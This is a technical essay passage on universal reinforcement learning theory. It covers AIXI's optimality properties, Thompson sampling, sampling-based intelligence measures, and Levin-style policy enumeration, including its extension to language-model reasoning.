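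"Always R" is not Pareto optimal in the three worlds alone. It earns 0, 3 and 0, while starting with R and switching to L if R gives no reward earns 2, 3 and 0. The two policies first differ in the second cycle, after R has given no reward. We can add a fourth world that gives no reward in the first cycle, then gives 1 in each remaining cycle if the agent's second action is R, and 0 otherwise. In this world "always R" earns 2 and the other policy earns 0, so the other policy is no longer at least as good in every world.

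The general proof starts with any policy and any rival that does better in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history. The proof constructs a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history and then rewards only the first policy's action. This environment stores only one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policy is not. The class of all computable environments therefore includes one where the policy does better than the rival, which makes every policy Pareto optimal in this class.

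### What AIXI fails to learn

Asymptotic optimality is another standard that doesn't use a prior. A policy meets it if, in every environment in the class, its value converges to the best value any policy could achieve from the same point on. A policy can therefore make early mistakes and still meet the standard.

Laurent Orseau proved in papers published in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails this test. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the argument. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other starts a detour that gives none. The detour lasts until the agent has missed nearly all the discounted reward that remained at its start, and then returns the agent to the same choice.

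If AIXI took the detour infinitely often, the value of its policy at the start of each detour would approach zero. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its estimate of that value would approach zero too. But the environment just described never loses weight in the mixture, and avoiding the detour has value 1/2 in that environment. The expected value of avoiding the detour therefore stays above some fixed positive number, so AIXI eventually stops taking the detour for good.

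A second environment could behave identically up to that point, after which the neglected action begins to give a reward of 1. AIXI never tries that action again, and AIXI's value stays 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The proof works for any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the effect does not require a contrived reference machine.

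AIXI shares this weakness with many other agents. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, where the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. An agent must keep exploring forever, or it may miss an improvement in one of its options. Each exploration must last long enough to reveal whether the option has improved, and this may reduce the agent's value by a fixed amount, so the shortfall keeps returning.

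A weaker standard only requires the average shortfall over the agent's life to go to zero. Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets it by adding periods of exploration to Bayes-optimal behaviour whenever it expects to learn enough. BayesExp needs a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, as it does when cycle t has weight 1/t², exploration takes up too much of the agent's life, and no deterministic policy can meet even the weaker standard.

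### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is another solution, and it relies on randomness. The agent draws one environment from the mixture, with a probability equal to that environment's current share. It acts for a while as if this environment were certain to be the real one, then updates the shares and draws again. In the three worlds, the starting shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the agent draws R first with probability 2/7.

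Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class. The agent may still make bad mistakes infinitely often, but they become ever less likely at any given time. The result holds for any countable class of environments, including random ones, as long as each starts with a positive weight. The choice of positive weights affects how quickly the agent learns, but not whether the guarantee holds.

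Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments the agent might draw. Some lead it to act nearly optimally in the real environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others promise more reward than the real environment can give, and the agent loses faith in them when the reward fails to arrive. The remaining ones promise too little. Acting on them may teach the agent nothing, but it will sometimes draw a better environment and earn more than the pessimistic ones predicted. The real environment's share never shrinks to zero, so these useful draws keep occurring. (Leike's proof for random environments takes a different route, because there a bad result may be mere bad luck.)

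Thompson sampling has a lower expected reward under the prior than AIXI. If the agent draws afresh in each of the three cycles and breaks ties in favour of L, its expected total in the three worlds is about 2.51, compared with 2.71 for AIXI. The loss can be much greater. Leike describes a set of n possible slot machines, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm always pays 1 - ε, one unknown arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If ε is small, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first arm, while Thompson sampling tries about n/2 arms before it finds the best one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, over 100 cycles the Bayes-optimal agent earns 1 less than the maximum total reward, and Thompson sampling earns about 50 less.

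Regret is how much less total reward an agent earns than the best policy for the real environment. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so that the average loss per cycle goes to zero. No agent can achieve this in every environment. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle forever and the right door to 0, and in another the doors are reversed. Whichever door an agent takes first, it loses 1 per cycle from then on in one of the two worlds.

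Leike therefore assumes recoverability. Suppose an agent acts as badly as possible up to cycle t and then switches to the optimal policy. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the value this agent can still obtain approaches the value available to an agent that acted optimally from the start. In such an environment, Thompson sampling's average regret per cycle goes to zero if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

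Recoverability is a demanding assumption under geometric discounting. The horizon stays the same length, so the environment must allow faster and faster recovery over time. The assumption is easier to satisfy with a slowly growing horizon, which gives the agent more time to repair its mistakes.

Without recoverability, an agent can behave disastrously and still be asymptotically optimal. After an R in world q3, every policy has a value of 0, so the ruined agent is acting optimally whatever it does. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to investigate possible traps, because one of them might lead to a great reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike still considers asymptotic optimality the only standard examined that is both objective and demanding enough to exclude some policies.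 It seems a poor replacement for AIXI in worlds like q3, where one experiment can ruin the agent permanently.

### Measuring real agents

No program can compute the Legg-Hutter score exactly, but a program can estimate it by sampling. Legg and Veness did this with a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine used a version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and they added an instruction that produces a random symbol. They generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling weights the environments without anyone having to compute their complexity.

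In each cycle, the program read the agent's latest action and some earlier ones. The first symbol of its output became the reward, on a scale from -100 to 100, and the next became the observation. Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, about one in ten. They also ran each program a second time with all rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score zero.

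They tested six agents. Random chose its actions by chance, and Freq usually chose the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations. Q(0), the more general Q(λ), and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate, used forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The sixth agent was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Each agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run, was tested on 10,000 sampled programs per test.

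In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness had expected, from Random at the bottom through Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) to MC-AIXI at the top. Scores were lower in shorter trials, where the agents had less time to learn. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which has a complex model of the world and learned slowly. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Basing its predictions on more of the recent past seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

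Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computing time, and none of this changed the results qualitatively. But these were all small changes to a single machine, and they acknowledged that they had only one data point. Their results suggest that a simple machine chosen in good faith can rank ordinary learning programs sensibly. This is compatible with the dogmatic prior, which shows the effect of a badly chosen machine.

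Legg and Veness also expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could practise on sampled environments first. The later work on dogmatic priors casts doubt on this. A dogmatic AIXI would follow its favoured policy during practice too, so unless the rewards became very low, it would gather no evidence against its belief that deviating would be worse.

The sampled environments were mostly short programs. Almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer. Those with fewer than 5 were not very interesting, while many with 30 looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. To get more precise estimates, they sampled more often from the types of program on which results varied most, and corrected for this in the average. This sampling method halved the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer. A high AIQ therefore shows skill at small abstract puzzles, but not necessarily at tasks that people care about.

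### Comparing a policy with random programs

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that depends less on the reference machine. It is based on how rarely a randomly drawn policy program would do as well as the policy being evaluated, where the chance of drawing a particular program of length l is 2^-l. If one draw in 1,024 would do as well, the policy scores 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2^10.

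We can do a small version of this calculation with the three worlds and their original weights. We draw one of the 128 lookup tables for three cycles uniformly at random, instead of drawing a program. Only 4 tables achieve AIXI's weighted sum of 1.1875, because five of the seven entries must be right and the other two are never used. The chance of drawing one of these tables is 1 in 32, so AIXI's policy gets 5 bits. "Always L" has a weighted sum of 0.9375, which 16 of the 128 tables match or exceed, so it gets 3 bits.

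Kosoy's measure evaluates a policy under every combination of a goal, given by a computable utility function, and a set of beliefs about the world, given by a universal machine that supplies a prior. It uses the pair that gives the policy the highest result. This alone would make any behaviour look clever, since every policy is perfect for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy therefore subtracts the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the machine. A goal made to fit a complicated policy is about as complicated as the policy itself, so the subtraction cancels the advantage. The same is true of a dogmatic prior that spells out the policy.

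The lengths of these descriptions are still measured on a reference machine, but replacing it changes the result by at most a constant number of bits, as with Kolmogorov complexity. The Legg-Hutter score has no such guarantee, and changing the machine can move a policy from nearly the bottom of its scale to nearly the top. The constant still makes small differences hard to interpret, so 5 bits against 3 would mean little outside the example.

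Kosoy's measure has a different problem with computing time. Without a limit on running time, a short program can search through an enormous number of plans and find an excellent one. Excellent behaviour may therefore have a short description, which limits how many bits the measure can assign to it. Kosoy accepts this objection and regards the version without time limits as a toy model. A realistic version would have to penalise programs for their running time as well as their length.

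### AIXI as an upper bound

One reply to Leike and Hutter is that any standard based on expected reward needs a prior. Their results apply to Bayes-optimal agents in general, and a narrower class of environments can remove some of the problems. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent does become asymptotically optimal if the mixture contains only finite environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation, and the agent's horizon keeps growing. But this requires assuming that the real environment belongs to that class. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard if it is treated as a theory relative to a reference machine. This seems right, because the claim that no agent scores higher than AIXI is true only if the score is defined with the same machine AIXI uses, and can otherwise be badly wrong.

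*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses AIXI as a standard for other agents. It describes a scale of intelligence that runs from human-level systems to superintelligence, defined as systems that outperform large groups of human experts at almost everything. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can approach but not reach. The report uses the Legg-Hutter score as the scale's formal basis but does not calculate any system's position on it.

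The report adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model. To compare it with the finished model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialized system might do better on a particular benchmark, but the report states that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones. Given the dogmatic prior, this holds only if the tasks are weighted as they are in AIXI's own prior.

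The report also considers the objection that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that will act in ours. If only tasks of present or future human interest counted, AIXI would lose many of its guarantees. A milder option is to give such tasks more weight, for instance by choosing a different reference machine. The report says this choice may matter in practice and suggests, as a possible remedy, training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. AIXI would then be the upper limit for a prior shaped by our world, and that limit would depend on who chose the data.

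## How to find a policy by enumerating programs

Policy enumeration tries programs as policies and keeps the first one that does the task well enough. Unlike AIXI, it uses no model of the world.

Some programs never halt, so the search has to divide its time among many programs instead of running each one to the end before starting the next. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to do this that takes a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, though the constant can be enormous. He had in mind problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number.

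### Levin search

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains Levin search by starting with two programs, either of which might solve a problem faster. Running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search extends this idea to all programs. Infinitely many programs can't have equal shares of the time, so a program of length l gets a share proportional to 2^-l.

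Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, sets out the search in phases:

1. In phase i, run every program of length l up to i for at most 2^(i-l) steps, including the steps needed to check its result.
2. If a program produces a correct result within its limit, stop and return that program.
3. Otherwise, go on to phase i + 1, where each program's limit is twice as high.

With only the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, the limits are:

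| Program | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 110 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 111 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose only program 110 solves the problem, it needs 3 steps to run and check, and the other programs run until they use up their time. Program 110 has too little time in phase 4 and succeeds in phase 5. The first four phases take 28 steps. Phase 5 takes 16 steps for program 0, 8 for program 10 and 3 for program 110, so the whole search takes 55 steps.

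Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, however many programs it includes, because a program of length l is limited to 2^i × 2^-l steps and, by the Kraft inequality, the values of 2^-l add up to at most 1. Let k be the length of a successful program plus the binary logarithm of the number of steps needed to run and check it. If k is a whole number, the program has enough time in phase k, so the search takes at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^k steps, which is less than 2^(k+1).

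If k is not a whole number, it must be rounded up. In the example, k is 3 + log₂ 3, or about 4.58. Without rounding, the formula gives 48 steps, which is too few. Rounding k up to 5 gives a correct limit of 64. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, presents a short proof by Solomonoff that needs no rounding because it assumes that the successful program exactly fills its time slot.

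For a policy of 10 bits that takes 200 steps to run and check, the formula gives a limit of 2 × 2^10 × 200 = 409,600 steps. This limit holds if the policy gets exactly 200 steps in the last phase. With the phases above, the policy gets 128 steps in phase 17 and 256 in phase 18, so the guaranteed limit is 2^19, or 524,288 steps. For a policy of 20 bits that also takes 200 steps, the formula gives a limit of about 419 million steps, or 537 million when the 200 is rounded up to 256.

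Each phase runs every program again from the beginning. This repeats work, but the search doesn't have to store unfinished calculations, and the repetition at most roughly doubles the total time. Using prefix-free programs has a larger effect on the total time. If every bit string were a program, the programs of each length would together take 2^i steps in phase i, and the limit for k = 18 would be 17 times as high.

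The search trades length off against speed, so a 10-bit policy that needs 200 steps has the same k as a 12-bit policy that needs 50. The lowest k of any program that solves a task is essentially Levin's complexity Kt, which can also measure the task's difficulty.

### The price of each extra bit

At a billion steps per second, the formula allows about 7 minutes to find a 30-bit policy that needs 200 steps. For the same number of steps, it allows about 5 days for a 40-bit policy and 14 years for a 50-bit policy. Fifty bits is roughly the length of six typed characters. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, quotes Legg and Veness's remark that, for an earlier intelligence test based on letter sequences, calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

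Changing the order of the search doesn't remove the problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses a simpler scheme from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. It numbers all programs and runs them one step at a time in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 3 every eighth. Hutter points out that Levin search is one of the numbered programs, so the simpler scheme is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor. But that factor is large, and Hutter recommends Levin search in practice.

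Hutter's own algorithm replaces the factor of 2^l with a factor of 5. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, and spends most of its time running the program with the best proven limit so far. It also needs a fixed amount of extra time that is exponential in the length of the proof. To prove that a program solves the problem, the method needs a precise specification of the problem, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have.

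### Judging a policy by repeated trials

Levin search relies on a quick and certain check of each candidate solution. For example, one multiplication confirms the factors of a number. Hutter notes that reinforcement learning doesn't fit this requirement. A policy can do well in one trial by luck, so a single good result doesn't show that the policy is good.

Hernández-Orallo adapts the search to tasks that involve chance. Each trial gives a score between 0 and 1. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and a policy is acceptable if its expected score is at least 1 - ε. The user also chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, because no number of trials can make the result certain. The phases and time limits stay the same, but the search now uses each program's time for repeated trials. After each trial, it updates the program's average score, then accepts the program, rejects it or runs another trial.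 If time runs out first, the search moves on to the next program.

The number of trials depends on how far the average is from the threshold and how much the scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n trials has a standard error of σ/√n. At 95% confidence, the true mean should lie within z = 1.96 standard errors of the average. To decide that the policy is above the threshold, this distance must be no larger than the margin between the average and the threshold:

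zσ/√n ≤ margin, so n ≥ z²σ²/margin²

Suppose a policy scores 1 in 80% of trials and 0 in the rest, so its mean score is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the margin is 0.1 and n must be at least 1.96² × 0.16/0.01 ≈ 61.5, or 62 trials. Raising the threshold to 0.75 halves the margin and roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, to 246. If the policy's mean is exactly at the threshold, no number of trials is enough.

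Repeated trials multiply the number of steps in the whole search. If the 10-bit policy takes 200 steps per trial and needs 62 trials, verifying it takes 12,400 steps, and the formula's limit rises from 409,600 steps to about 25 million. Making the policy 6 bits longer would raise the limit by almost the same amount. Bad policies that take a long time to reject can't push the total above the limit, because none of them runs for longer than its slot.

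Hernández-Orallo's main example is a task that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The subject sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more dots. A policy can still do well without counting, by picking random points on each panel and choosing the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It is right 74.6% of the time with 10 points per panel, 84.95% with 50 and 86.75% with 100.

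Many animal studies use 80% correct as the threshold for success. By the formula above, the search needs about 250 trials to reject the 10-point policy at that threshold, 201 to accept the 50-point policy, and 97 to accept the 100-point policy. The 100-point policy takes twice as much computation per trial as the 50-point policy but needs fewer than half as many trials, so verifying it takes slightly less computation overall. A search that accounts for the computation used in checking may therefore find a slower policy with clearer results sooner than a faster one.

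### Lucky acceptances

A 95% confidence level is less reassuring when the search tests thousands of programs. A policy whose true mean is exactly at the threshold has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so about 25 out of 1,000 such policies would pass. Most bad policies are well below the threshold and less likely to pass, but the number of programs grows with every phase. The search also checks the average after every trial, which gives each policy many chances to pass while its average is high by luck.

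The danger is greatest at the start. If the first three trials all succeed, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the formula requires no further trials. A policy that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of starting this way. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo starts each program's record with two invented scores, a 0 and a 1. Even a policy that always scores 1 then needs 4 trials to pass a threshold of 0.5, and one that always scores 0.51 needs 93.

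The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for multiple tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 programs, the rate drops from 5% to 0.005%, z rises from 1.96 to about 4.06, and the policy in the first example needs about 264 trials instead of 62. When a policy passes, Hernández-Orallo's procedure instead runs some extra trials, for instance 30, before it stops the search. A policy that succeeds half the time has only about a 2% chance of averaging 0.7 or more over 30 new trials. Few policies get this far, so the extra trials add little to the total time. Wrong rejections are less serious, because a rejected program is tested again in the next phase.

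These rules are approximations. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and trials are independent, but trials are not independent if the policy remembers earlier ones. Hernández-Orallo concedes that exact rules for acceptance and rejection would be very difficult to find.

### A policy that does its own searching

An agent that keeps its memory between trials can carry out the enumeration itself. Hernández-Orallo describes a policy called "find-L-best", where L stands for program length, which tries every program on as many trials as necessary, then uses the best one in all later trials. A variant called "find-LS-best" also counts computational steps, S, and looks for a policy that is efficient as well as good. Hernández-Orallo likens the two to AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl.

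Find-L-best may perform terribly for a very long time and still be acceptable. Suppose it scores 0 for a million trials and then finds a policy that scores 0.9. Its average score reaches 0.45 after two million trials and 0.8 after nine million. With unlimited trials, the average approaches 0.9, because the first million trials become a negligible share of the total.

A program that translates English into Spanish must contain a lot of information about both languages, but find-L-best can be short because it only enumerates other programs. If the number of trials is unlimited, find-L-best may therefore be the shortest acceptable policy for translation. In a task where the agent only has to repeat what it has just seen, "copy the observation" is shorter than find-L-best.

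Ignoring the number of steps also affects which policy the search chooses. In the task with the dots, a program that picks an enormous number of points may be as short as one that picks 50, and it scores higher. In a test of reaction time, a program that checks for the signal a million times a second does slightly better than one that checks ten times a second. Find-LS-best would choose the program that takes fewer steps if its score is good enough. But if the agent has only a few trials, the search may use them all.

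Trying programs blindly can also be much slower than learning from the task's feedback. Hernández-Orallo considers a task in which the agent must produce the same long text in every trial and sees the correct text after each attempt. If the text is 1,000 random bits, a search for a program that contains it would take more than 2^1000 steps. "Copy the text from the previous trial" is a far shorter program and succeeds from the second trial on. The enumeration therefore has to include policies that learn during their trials, and each of them needs enough trials to show what it has learned.

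### Resets, traps and unknown limits

In Levin's original setting, every program faces the same problem, and failed attempts don't change it. This may not hold for an agent acting in an environment. Hernández-Orallo points out that animals and some AI systems cannot be reset between trials, so earlier trials influence later ones. If a maze doesn't return the agent to the start, a poor policy may score well because the previous policy left the agent next to the exit.

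Irreversible actions do more lasting damage. In world q3 of the earlier example, the first R permanently ends all reward. If a search without resets tests "always R" before "always L", "always L" scores 0, although it would have earned the maximum of 3 if tested first. The search rejects the right policy and can never find an acceptable one. Find-L-best and find-LS-best both have this problem because they test programs by letting them act. Counting running time doesn't help, since "always R" is as quick as "always L".

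Another difficulty is that the best possible score may be unknown. Hernández-Orallo proves that the search always ends if some computable policy achieves the best score and the user knows that score. The user can then set the threshold below it by the tolerance. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so with a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the best policy needs about 97 trials at most. But if the threshold is higher than any policy can reach, such as guessing fair coin flips correctly 90% of the time, the search never ends. A threshold that is too low ends the search early with a mediocre policy.

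Find-L-best has the same problem in a different form, because it must decide when to stop searching and use what it has found. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applies a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman devised for choosing which boxes to open when their prizes are unknown and each has a cost to open. Each box has a reservation value, the prize already in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box would equal the cost. Suppose trying a line of search deducts 0.02 from the payoff and has a 10% chance of a score of 1, and otherwise scores 0. Its reservation value is 0.8, because 0.1 × (1 - 0.8) = 0.02. It is worth trying if the best score so far is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9. The rule is to try the line with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when no remaining line's value exceeds the best score so far. This is optimal only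 if the chances are known in advance and the result of one line reveals nothing about another. An agent in a new environment would first have to learn to forecast its own progress.

### How experience shortens the search

Solomonoff saw that Levin's bound also shows how much past experience can speed up a search. If A is the best solver for a task, a universal search takes at most about 2^l(A) times as long as A, where l(A) is the length of A in bits. That length depends on the description language, and a language improved by experience can make A shorter. Saving 8 bits divides the factor by 2^8 = 256.

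Chedid describes a method that Solomonoff proposed in 1985 for shortening the search. The machine stores its solutions to earlier problems, and new programs can refer to them instead of containing them. Suppose a policy consists of three 30-bit routines that the machine has already stored. If a reference to each routine takes 6 bits, the policy shrinks from 90 bits to 18, and the limit on search time falls by a factor of 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21.

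These references shorten the codes of programs that use the library, so by the Kraft inequality other programs must have longer codes. One safe arrangement spends half the search time on programs that use the library and half on the original enumeration. The search then takes at most twice as long as before, even if the library is useless for the task, and may take a tiny fraction of the time if the library is useful.

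Solomonoff calls a system of this kind "The Baby Machine" in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*. It starts with very simple problems and uses their solutions to work out which programs are likely to solve harder ones. It updates these probabilities after each round and moves on to problems it could not have solved at the beginning.

Small-scale experiments have supported the idea. *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) used Levin search to find policies for mazes that the agent could only partly see. The search solved mazes with many more states and obstacles than earlier researchers had managed, and easily outperformed Q-learning. The plain search started from scratch each time, so the paper added a version that raised the probability of instructions from successful programs, which made later searches much faster.

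Schmidhuber (2002) went further in *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* by letting programs reuse whole pieces of earlier solutions. After practising on simpler tasks, the system found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, but the program that generates them can be short. In both experiments the tasks resembled one another, which is when Solomonoff's method should help.

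### Language models as searchers

Achille and Soatto extend these results to agents built on language models. These models solve problems by writing a chain of reasoning, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They choose each token partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem quickly on one attempt and fail on the next. To measure how long a model takes, Achille and Soatto divide the length of a successful chain by the probability that the model produces it, and call the result "proper time".

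The division prevents lucky guesses from looking like fast solutions. Suppose a secret string of 20 bits can be found only by trying candidates. A program that tries them all may need 2^20 steps. Another program guesses the first 10 bits at random and tries all possibilities for the rest. It needs only 2^10 steps when it succeeds, but its guess is right with probability 2^-10. Its proper time is 2^10 divided by 2^-10, which is also 2^20.

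A version of Levin search that explores many chains side by side can find a solution in at most about twice the proper time. Sampling one chain after another and running each to its end can take infinitely long on average, because a few chains may be extremely long. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model isn't an optimal solver by itself and needs a search procedure around it that divides time among several attempts.

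Training can speed up the search by making a successful chain more probable. A model that gives a chain the probability 2^-l in effect describes it in l bits. If training raises the probability of a successful chain from 2^-40 to 2^-30, the description becomes 10 bits shorter and the search 1,024 times faster. The central theorem states that the binary logarithm of the speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data and the solution share, which is the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution. A good hint in the prompt that supplies 10 relevant bits can also make the search about 1,000 times faster.

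Once proper time is defined, the theorem follows in a line of algebra, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge. It compares the same chain before and after training, so it leaves out any gain from learning a shorter one. It also assumes that the agent can check every proposed solution. This is realistic for a formal proof or a program with a complete set of tests, but Achille and Soatto don't address the many tasks that have no such check.

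Achille and Soatto also derive an upper limit on the speed-up that training can give. If one process generates both the training data and the new tasks independently, the data can only help by revealing something about that process. The logarithm of the speed-up therefore can't exceed the process's Kolmogorov complexity. A process with a complexity of 20 bits allows a speed-up of about a million at most, however much data there is. Larger speed-ups require a complex process that still has reusable parts. Achille and Soatto assume that human text comes from such a process, based on Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text keeps growing with their length. From this they estimate that a model needs about 100,000 training tokens to get most of the possible speed-up on solutions of 10,000 tokens. They consider this realistic for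 adapting a trained model to reasoning tasks, but far too low for training one from scratch.

Under the same theory, an agent that succeeds by brute force may have learned little. If a task takes 2^40 steps without training and the agent may use 2^20, it must learn at least 20 bits of relevant information. With 2^30 steps it needs only 10 bits, and with 2^40 it needs none. Achille and Soatto call an agent at this extreme a savant, because it gets every answer right without learning anything that would help with another task. For example, a chess program with unlimited time could find the best move by examining every possible continuation.

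The argument shows that a large enough budget makes learning unnecessary, but not that real models stop learning as their budgets grow. Each extra bit of program length doubles the search, so brute force remains impractical for most nontrivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo calls even a space of 200-bit policies "really challenging" to search without prior knowledge. The argument is more relevant to tests made up of easy tasks, where a high score may reflect a large budget. Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of computing time and penalizing time in the training reward. They note that the training of many reasoning models already includes a similar penalty, usually to save money, and argue that it also makes the models learn more.

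## What policy enumeration shares with AIXI and where it differs

In two footnotes, Hernández-Orallo says that find-L-best is "in a way" like AIXI and that find-LS-best, which also counts computational steps, is similarly like AIXItl, without arguing for either comparison there. The comparison holds well for what the procedures assume and the computing resources they need, but less well for what they do with each program.

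### What the two have in common

AIXI and policy enumeration both consider every program that a universal machine can run, so neither needs any knowledge of the task in advance. Both favour short programs, halving a program's weight with each extra bit, and both need exponentially more computation as programs get longer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts AIXItl's computing time at roughly t × 2^l per cycle, where l is the maximum length of a policy and t is the maximum number of steps it may take per cycle. Levin search has a similar upper bound. With l = 10 and t = 200, AIXItl needs about 200,000 steps, while a Levin search for a 10-bit policy that takes 200 steps to run and check needs at most about twice that. But AIXItl repeats this computation in every cycle, whereas the search does it once and then runs only the policy it found.

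AIXI looks even more like policy search in its functional form, which is a maximization over policies. An exhaustive policy search that scored all 128 lookup tables for the three worlds by their weighted sums would be AIXI. Ordinary policy search instead scores policies through trials in the real environment and stops at the first one that is good enough.

AIXI also considers many possible worlds and never settles on one. If several programs describe the same world, AIXI adds up their weights, so a world with many short descriptions gets more weight. In a policy search, a second program for the same policy adds nothing and may repeat a failed test.

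A bad reference machine therefore affects policy enumeration and AIXI differently. If the right policy is 10 bits longer on the new machine, the search may take about 1,000 times as long, but it still finds the policy, provided that each trial starts afresh. The search tries a poor policy with a very short program early and discards it after it fails its trials. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI may follow such a policy forever without testing an alternative.

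### Short worlds with long policies

We can infer little about the length of a good policy from the length of the program for its world. Hernández-Orallo notes that two tasks with very similar shortest descriptions can have very different policies, and that tasks with very different descriptions can share a policy. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page or two, and changing the goal from winning to losing changes that description only slightly, but a program that plays well under one goal is of little use under the other.

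The reverse case is a world in which L always gives a reward of 1 while a screen displays an encyclopedia, page by page. The world program must contain the whole encyclopedia, but the policy "always L" takes only a few bits, so a policy search would find it almost at once. AIXI gives this exact world a minute weight, but that does little harm here because programs that give the same rewards and display other text also count in favour of L.

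For an agent with a fixed lifetime, a world with a short program requires a long policy only when running time counts. If running time doesn't count, an optimal policy can consist of a copy of the world program and a general planner that works through every possible future. A world of 100 bits then needs a policy of only 100 bits plus the bits needed for the planner and the number of cycles. In chess, this policy would take far too long to make its first move. Policies that play well in a reasonable time are the long ones. Find-L-best could choose the slow planner, while find-LS-best would tend to favor a longer program that is much faster.

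### The search in a world with a trap

Suppose the real environment is q3, where the first R ends all reward for good, and the search tries "always R" before "always L", with three cycles for each test. (Since q3 involves no chance, one test per policy is enough.)

| | Cycles 1–3: "always R" | Cycles 4–6: "always L" | Cycles 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 0 | 0 | 0, whatever the policy |
| Reset every three cycles | 0 | 3 | 3, still with "always L" |

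With resets, only the first trial fails. The second trial runs "always L", which earns the maximum of 3, so the search stops. The total over ten trials is 27 out of a possible 30.

AIXI, with the original weights, plays L from the start and collects all 30. It evaluates R only in its calculation, which also accounts for the reset if its world programs include one. Without a reset, the trap does more damage as the lifetime grows, so L's lead over R in the weighted sum rises from 0.3125 for three cycles to 0.5 for six. With a reset every three cycles, the lead stays at 0.3125, because the trap can spoil only one trial.

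AIXI avoids the trap because its prior is favourable. On the reference machine that runs q2 as a 1-bit program, AIXI starts with R and triggers the trap in the first cycle. A search that happened to try "always L" first would earn 3 in the same world. Without resets, both procedures therefore depend on the reference machine, which sets the weights of the worlds for AIXI and the order of the policies for the search. AIXI still has an advantage because it takes the danger of R into account if q3 is in the mixture, while the search orders policies without regard to how dangerous they are.

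Some methods assume that the problem doesn't arise. Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Direct Policy Search (2011) enumerates computable policies and evaluates each by repeated interaction with the environment. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, it requires a task divided into episodes of limited length, which amounts to a guaranteed reset.

A real trial measures the reward that the environment gives, whether or not any program describes that environment. AIXI's calculation, by contrast, can remain permanently wrong if the mixture contains nothing like the real environment, for instance because no program can simulate it.

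### Mixed procedures

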